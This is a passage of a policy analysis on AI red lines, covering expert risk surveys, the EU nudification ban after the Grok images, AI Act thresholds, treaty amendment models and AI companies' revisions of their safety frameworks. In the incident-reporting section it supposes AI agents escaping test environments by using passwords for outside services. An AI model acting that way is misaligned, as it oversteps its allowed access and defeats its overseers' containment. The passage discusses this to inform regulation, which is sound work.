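Foundations still fund work on AI's social effects despite concern about extinction. Ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years to work on democracy, labour, education and other areas, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Spending had only begun by May 2026, when the programme awarded $8 million and committed another $10 million to an open call (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026).

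These figures cannot show whether the foundations would have given more if nobody had talked about extinction. Donors who feared extreme AI risks might have moved money from work on AI bias or from unrelated causes such as malaria, or they might have been new donors who cut nothing. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow individual donors and see what, if anything, they cut when they started funding work on extreme risks.

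### How do experts rank the two kinds of harm?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable but less tangible damage, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

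The experts expected several different risks to cause about equally severe harm if nobody took additional precautions. On a scale from 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each averaged 3.49, concentration of power 3.47, and false information 3.44. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for concentration of power. With pragmatic precautions, their estimates fell to 12% and 11%.

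Over-reliance ranked 20th in severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, possibly because only people with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity, whereas everyone could choose it as a top concern. The severity scale also suited over-reliance poorly, because its ten areas of harm included physical injury, financial loss and privacy but not lost skills or weaker friendships. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to imagine for security harms than for gradual social and economic ones.

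The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and these probabilities are probably too high. People who agree to take part in such a survey may be unusually worried, and subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

The comparison between risks is more useful, and it weakens the case for a short list of prohibitions. Even if only irreversible catastrophes justify prohibition, some gradual harms could qualify. If a few companies or officials slowly gained control of an economy and its elections, the result could be as hard to reverse as an engineered pandemic, and the experts thought it nearly as likely to become catastrophic. However, nobody asked the experts which measures would be effective, so the comparison does not show that prohibition would work.

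### Can the same institutions do both jobs?

Researchers who study extreme risks and those who study gradual harms mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their vocabulary. They found 2,874 papers on AI safety, which includes loss of control, 2,959 on AI ethics, which includes bias and accountability, and only 609 that combined the two. In their co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations were between safety researchers or between ethics researchers, rather than across the two groups.

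The camps differ in method as well as subject. Safety researchers tend to look for properties they can test in a model, while ethics researchers also study the companies and institutions around it. Roytburg and Miller describe a "scoping argument" against the ethics camp, that engineers cannot easily turn a demand for justice into a requirement for a model. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so a regulator could hire some people who understand both.

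A regulator would need different tests for different harms. It would need biologists and a secure laboratory to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, and survey experts and data on users to find out whether a chatbot changes votes. However, it could use many of the same legal powers for both, including powers to demand documents, examine models and fine companies.

The laws and codes in force show what happens when governments combine the two jobs and when they separate them.

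| Instrument | Extreme risks | Gradual harms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for developers of the riskiest models | Bans on social scoring and some manipulation |
| EU code of practice | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Large-scale manipulation |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks | Outside their scope |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Outside their scope | Some harms to users, mainly through warnings and safeguards |

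*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the two state laws' focus on catastrophic risks. This focus makes the duties easier to define. But California's SB 53 counts deaths from a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations would not meet its definition of a catastrophe. California must address such cases through other laws, including its law on companion chatbots.

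OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is the best evidence that a focus on extreme risks can lead a company to drop gradual ones. The EU code, a broader instrument, kept a gradual harm on the company's list in this case.

Saeri and colleagues point out that technical safeguards in a model cannot resolve problems that come from market structure, such as concentrated power. Those problems are partly the responsibility of competition authorities and labour ministries. A government that assigned every gradual harm to its AI regulator, however broad its remit, might give the job to the wrong institution.

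### Would ordinary law be enough?

Kratsios's preference for sector rules makes sense where a capable regulator already exists. Hung and colleagues found little AI-specific coverage of finance and healthcare, but note that general rules already regulate both industries heavily. A bank that uses AI to mislead customers may already be breaking the law, and the financial regulator knows more about banks than a new AI agency would. Hung and colleagues also warn that general rules may miss some problems, such as decisions that nobody can explain.

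Lawsuits work less well for gradual harms and catastrophes than for harms in between, where the victim can identify the cause and the company can pay. In the earlier example of a chatbot that changed 50,000 votes, no individual voter could prove that it had changed theirs. If a company worth $100 billion causes a catastrophe with $1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the company has no financial reason to prevent the other $900 billion.

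### Do slow harms weaken red lines?

Over-reliance on AI, a gradual harm, can weaken a red line for an extreme risk. Enforcing a red line against AI helping people build biological weapons requires people who can tell whether a company has crossed it. Suppose a regulator starts using AI to read companies' safety reports, and it works so well that the regulator stops hiring biologists. If a report five years later left out a dangerous test result and the AI missed the omission, nobody at the regulator would know enough to ask about it.

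This supports working on both kinds of harm, but it does not mean both need prohibitions. The regulator could solve its problem by keeping three biologists on staff. The broader claim that democratic erosion weakens red lines is also hard to test, because governments have enforced so few of them.

Human rights law is a shared foundation, but it does not settle where the red lines should go. Global Partners Digital argues that this law already requires governments to restrict practices they cannot show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. A proportionality test weighs benefits against harms, whereas a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefits. For instance, police might argue that scanning every face in a station for one hour was a proportionate way to find a kidnapped child. Lawmakers who wanted an absolute ban would have to decide in advance that no such argument could succeed.

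### Does a longer list make agreement harder?

By simple arithmetic, a short list of prohibitions is more likely to be accepted in full than a long one. If a government has a 90% chance of accepting each prohibition, and its objections are unrelated, it has a 73% chance of accepting all of a list of three but only a 35% chance of accepting all of a list of ten. The relative difference is greater when many governments must agree.

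But a longer list of red lines can also give more governments a reason to join. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* reports that Kenya's AI strategy is concerned with labour displacement, the power of platforms and "data colonialism". A treaty limited to weapons and loss of control would not address these problems, yet Kenya would be expected to help enforce limits on models that companies build elsewhere. If the treaty also restricted surveillance or manipulation, Kenya might be more willing to support the rest.

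American states provide some evidence that broader AI laws are harder to agree on. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad laws against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado passed one in 2024 but, after years of debate, greatly reduced its scope. MultiState reports that Texas passed a broad AI law only after legislators had removed many of its duties for private companies. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes a shift from comprehensive bills to bills on particular subjects, such as chatbots and health systems.

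These cases do not show that gradual harms were the obstacle. Six states under Democratic control and eight under Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026. Only states under Democratic control have passed safety laws for the most powerful models. Narrow bills about a familiar harm therefore won wider support than narrow bills about catastrophe. The comparison is not entirely fair, because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 said the federal government should not override state laws on child safety, and many chatbot laws address child safety. Requiring a warning is also easier than prohibiting a product.

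International experience is just as mixed. The United States and China accepted a single principle on nuclear weapons, which fits the case for a short list. But the UN talks on autonomous weapons also had a single subject and failed, while every UNESCO member endorsed a wide-ranging, non-binding recommendation. Agreement seems to depend more on how much a prohibition would require the most powerful governments to give up than on how many other prohibitions are on the list.

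An AI treaty could also put different red lines in separate protocols, so that governments would not have to choose between one long list and one short one. The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty like this, whose protocols cover different weapons and which lets a state join some of them without accepting all. Under such an AI treaty, a government could accept a ban on AI help with biological weapons without waiting for others to define manipulation. But governments might sign only the protocols on extreme risks and put off the rest, which is what critics of the focus on extreme risks fear.

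## How can limits adapt without being worn away?

A limit goes out of date if it never changes, but soon stops binding anyone if it is easy to change. The first problem arose in American food law. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, so the ban came to cover risks too small to matter. In 1977 it led the Food and Drug Administration to propose banning the sweetener saccharin, which had given rats bladder tumours. Congress kept saccharin on sale, and scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats.

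A limit that bends too easily fails through salami tactics, because nobody objects to any one small exception. Regulators can guard against both failures if they separate three things that might change:

- The prohibition: what nobody may do, such as release a model that substantially helps people make biological weapons.
- The measure: how a regulator tests for it, such as an uplift study.
- The number: the result at which the prohibition applies, such as a gain of 25 percentage points.

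Congress had fixed the aim, the measure and the number all at once. Keeping dangerous carcinogens out of food is still a good aim, but tests on rats were an imperfect measure and a limit of zero was unworkable. Tests of AI go out of date much faster than tests of food. A regulator may have to replace an AI test every year as models reach full marks, without becoming any more tolerant of biological weapons.

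### A ban added after the harm

The EU's newest red line covers "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The European Parliament had called for action against them in November 2025, according to 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). The problem became much more visible after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X, to undress photographs of women and children. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

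The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a sample to estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. At least 23,000 of them were child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed Grok's features before adding them (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and one classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

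On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act. This gave legislators an existing bill to which they could add a nudification ban. Parliament included the ban in its position on the bill in March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The law took effect on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December, eleven months after the surge in images began.

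The text of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions where national law permits them, for example for police work or safety testing. The bans apply in three situations:

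- A company sells a system intended to make such material.
- A company sells a system from which people can predictably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes, and it has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.
- Someone deploys a system in order to make such material.

The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, medical images made with consent or virtual changing rooms that do not expose the customer. It also does not cover partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so it might still allow some of the Grok images, such as those that put a stranger in a bikini.

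The ban is a red line for an app built to undress people without their consent, since no safeguard would make the app legal. It works more like a capability threshold for a general image generator, because the company may sell the system if its safeguards match the state of the art. If developers invent a better filter in 2028, companies may have to adopt something as good, without any amendment to the law.

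The ban has had little visible effect so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, only the ban's second day, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies do not yet have its final interpretation.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just stronger enforcement of the rules it had. Existing law may well have been enough for X. But the duties at issue in the Commission's investigation apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 nudification sites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The ban gives regulators direct legal grounds to act against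 those sites, whatever their size.

### The same law loosened other rules

The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies that sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

Parliament and the Council explain in the law that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities, so companies would have faced higher costs than expected. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once standards and other support were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, legislators refused and set fixed dates. Fixed dates were the better choice, because under a conditional start anyone who slowed down the standards would also have delayed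 the duties.

Some products will remain exempt after the delay ends. A company that puts a recruitment system on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects to the ban as well as the delay. The groups agree that the abuse is serious, but they think legislators rushed the drafting and could restrict consensual adult content and sexual health information. They also object that legislators bypassed the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. Their larger fear is that implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena" if companies can get rules reopened before those rules apply.

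Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the bill through Parliament, defends it in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. He says it extended some deadlines to provide legal certainty, kept the Act's structure and strengthened protections where possible.

Late standards are a reasonable ground for a delay. But the bill combined the delay with the ban on fake nudes, so a legislator who wanted to protect women from those images by December also had to vote for a weaker timetable on recruitment software. Separate votes would have made it clearer which changes had support of their own.

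### The AI Act's own procedures

Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change. It can only propose changes, which Parliament and the Council must then pass into law. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law, which is quick by EU standards.

The Commission has more freedom over the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it at any time.

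The threshold needs this flexibility because training keeps getting more efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act came into force in August 2024 would have taken 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many, two years later. A company could then build an equally capable model and stay well below the threshold. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted compute limits to change as algorithms improve.

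A regulator who wants to catch models at a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. One who wants to examine only the few strongest models should raise it as companies spend more on training, because more models then pass 10²⁵ operations, including some far behind the leaders. Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for before anyone can say whether an update has weakened it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, which makes an outdated number less harmful.

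### Treaties that were built to change

The Montreal Protocol has a fast procedure for changing its limits and deadlines. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. As evidence of ozone damage grew, they agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

They did this through "adjustments", which apply to chemicals already on the treaty's list. If governments cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can pass an adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every party about six months later, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new group of chemicals is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that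 ratify it. Governments added hydrofluorocarbons this way in 2016.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with new inventions differently, by banning any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if it was unknown when governments signed. Separate schedules list the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. When attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the weapon was already illegal, but it was not on the schedules. Members added it in November 2019, in the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997, and the change applied from June 2020.

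A change to the schedules can take effect without a vote if the convention's executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If one objects, all the members decide together. Changing the main text is much harder because a single vote against an amendment defeats it.

| Law or treaty | Harder to change | Easier to change | How the easier part changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | List of prohibited practices | Compute threshold | Commission decides, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
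| Montreal Protocol | List of controlled chemicals | Amounts and deadlines | Vote that binds every party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on chemical weapons | Lists for declaration and inspection | Recommendation that stands if nobody objects, otherwise a vote |

An AI treaty could copy this structure, but its technical part would have to cover more. A tonne of refrigerant gas is the same quantity in every country and every year, so governments only had to negotiate how many tonnes to allow. For AI, they would also have to keep revising the unit of measurement. The chemical weapons ban also depends on intent, and a company that releases a general-purpose model rarely intends the harm the model might do.

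### How AI companies have rewritten their limits

AI companies can change their own limits without anyone else's approval. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their safety frameworks more than once since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first of the main ones. One way to judge a revision is to ask whether the company would have made the same change if it had no competitors.

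Some revisions can be justified without appealing to competition. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the longest period between full assessments of its models, from three months to six, explaining that testing so often had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. This loosened a rule, but the reason would apply even to a company with no rivals. In 2025 Google DeepMind made its framework stricter by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, so competition is an unlikely motive.

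Other revisions are openly about competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to publicly announce the adjustment, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI reasons that withholding a model protects people less once a similar one is on sale. But if every company followed the same policy, the least careful developer would set the standard, and each of the others could truthfully say it had added very little risk.

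Anthropic had mixed motives for its largest revision. In 2023 it had promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with the much more conditional promises that now apply to its threshold on self-improvement. It explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a line, that governments had done little, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest security requirements alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself unilaterally while competitors raced ahead.

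The difficulty with testing is real and would justify better tests or a wider safety margin, but it does not by itself justify a weaker promise to stop. The argument about rivals does justify a weaker promise, if one accepts that a careful company does more good at the front of the race than outside it. But the same argument would have applied in 2023, and other people can rely very little on a commitment that lasts only until competition makes it hard to keep.

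Timing can make even a sensible revision look suspect. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic announced that it was switching on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for those safeguards to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company may also be right that its threshold on new weapons was badly worded, but it reached that view after finding that many models already met the threshold as written. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company that makes such a change is correcting a mistake or avoiding a limit that has become inconvenient.

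The Future Society reports the idea of having developers make a tamper-proof record, before releasing a system, of what it can do and what limits apply to it. A developer could still change its policy later, but it couldn't pretend that the new version had been the plan all along.

### Learning from incidents

A separate session of the Athens Roundtable covered how to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents. The Future Society argues that incident reports should be used to set and update red lines, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose system might do. Incidents could show that a threshold is in the wrong place, that systems are getting close to one, or that no red line covers a particular harm.

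Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports in a year of AI agents escaping test environments, and 24 involve agents that had been given passwords for outside services. The regulator could add a containment test for such agents to its technical rules within weeks. If the reports instead described a kind of abuse that no law mentioned, the regulator could send the evidence to legislators. Nudification would have been a strong candidate for such a referral well before Grok, given how many people were visiting sites that offered it.

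The regulator would also need to know how much people use the systems. If reports rise from 40 to 80 while use grows from 10 million sessions to 40 million, the rate has halved, from 4 per million to 2. A rise in reports might also just mean that companies are reporting more honestly, and a regulator who tightened the rules after every rise would teach them to report less.

Incident reports are least useful for the worst risks, because a report on an engineered pandemic would come after the harm the red line was meant to prevent. For those risks, the regulator needs reports of near misses, such as a test in which a model produced dangerous instructions before a filter caught them.

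### A fixed rule with an adjustable annex

These cases suggest a two-part design. The main text of a law or treaty would state a few prohibitions in terms of the harm to be prevented, and only a full amendment could change them. A technical annex would contain the tests, numbers and comparison groups. An independent scientific body would review the annex at least once a year, using incident reports and new research.

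Tightening the annex would be easier than loosening it:

| | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A plausible sign that the limit is too lax | Strong evidence that it is too strict |
| Decision | The regulator alone | The regulator and an independent panel |
| Start | Within weeks | After a public waiting period |
| Models under assessment | The new limit applies | The old limit still applies |

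The rule in the last row would stop a company from getting a limit relaxed just as its own model reached it. Governments could also rule out competition as a reason to loosen a limit, so a company would have to show the danger was smaller than people had thought.

The case for requiring less evidence to tighten a limit than to loosen it rests on the losses from being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a stricter limit is needed, *L* the loss from not having it when it is needed, and *K* the loss from having it when it isn't. The stricter limit is worth having if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *K*/(*K* + *L*). If the loss from too little protection would be nine times the loss from too much, the break-even point is 10%. A regulator should then tighten the limit if the chance that the stricter one is needed is above 10%, and loosen it only when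 it is more than 90% sure that the stricter limit is unnecessary.

For engineered pathogens, the ratio is probably far higher than nine. For a rule on how often a companion app may send notifications, the two harms might be about equal. The break-even point would then be 50%, and there would be no reason to favour strictness. The annex should therefore make limits on irreversible harms the hardest to loosen, and treat loosening and tightening more evenly for most other harms.

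### Would this lock in early mistakes?

A rule that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen will tend to become too strict. Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance each year of tightening a limit for a reason that later proves wrong. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If nobody can reverse these mistakes, they accumulate, and researchers may lose useful tools because of evidence like the rat tumours.

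An emergency tightening could expire after a year, restoring the earlier limit, unless the independent panel confirmed it. This would make it harder for a government to use the fast procedure to punish a company it disliked. The main prohibition should not expire this way, because a deadlocked parliament could then legalise a dangerous practice by doing nothing.

Regulators also need to be able to replace a bad test without going through the whole procedure for loosening a limit. They could run the old and new tests on the same models. If the old test flagged 6 of 20 models and the new one flagged the same 6, the change would be neutral. If the new test flagged only 4, the regulator would have to treat the change as a loosening and justify it. The Omnibus has a similar condition, under which rules for particular products may replace some of the AI Act's duties only if they protect people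 at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall.

A mistake in a treaty's main text is harder to repair than one in its annex. For example, a treaty that banned any software able to copy itself would cover every computer worm. Drafters can reduce this risk by prohibiting systems that could spread beyond anyone's ability to stop them, and putting the tests for that in the annex.

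Moving too much into the annex creates the opposite danger. A regulator under pressure could keep a ban on "substantial" help with weapons but define "substantial" as a gain of 90 percentage points. The main text therefore needs an outer limit that the annex cannot exceed, and courts need the power to enforce it.

Even then, a government may believe that a treaty has locked in a serious error that other members refuse to correct. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. An AI treaty could include the same right. A country that used it would have to announce and explain its decision, and its rivals would have three months to respond.
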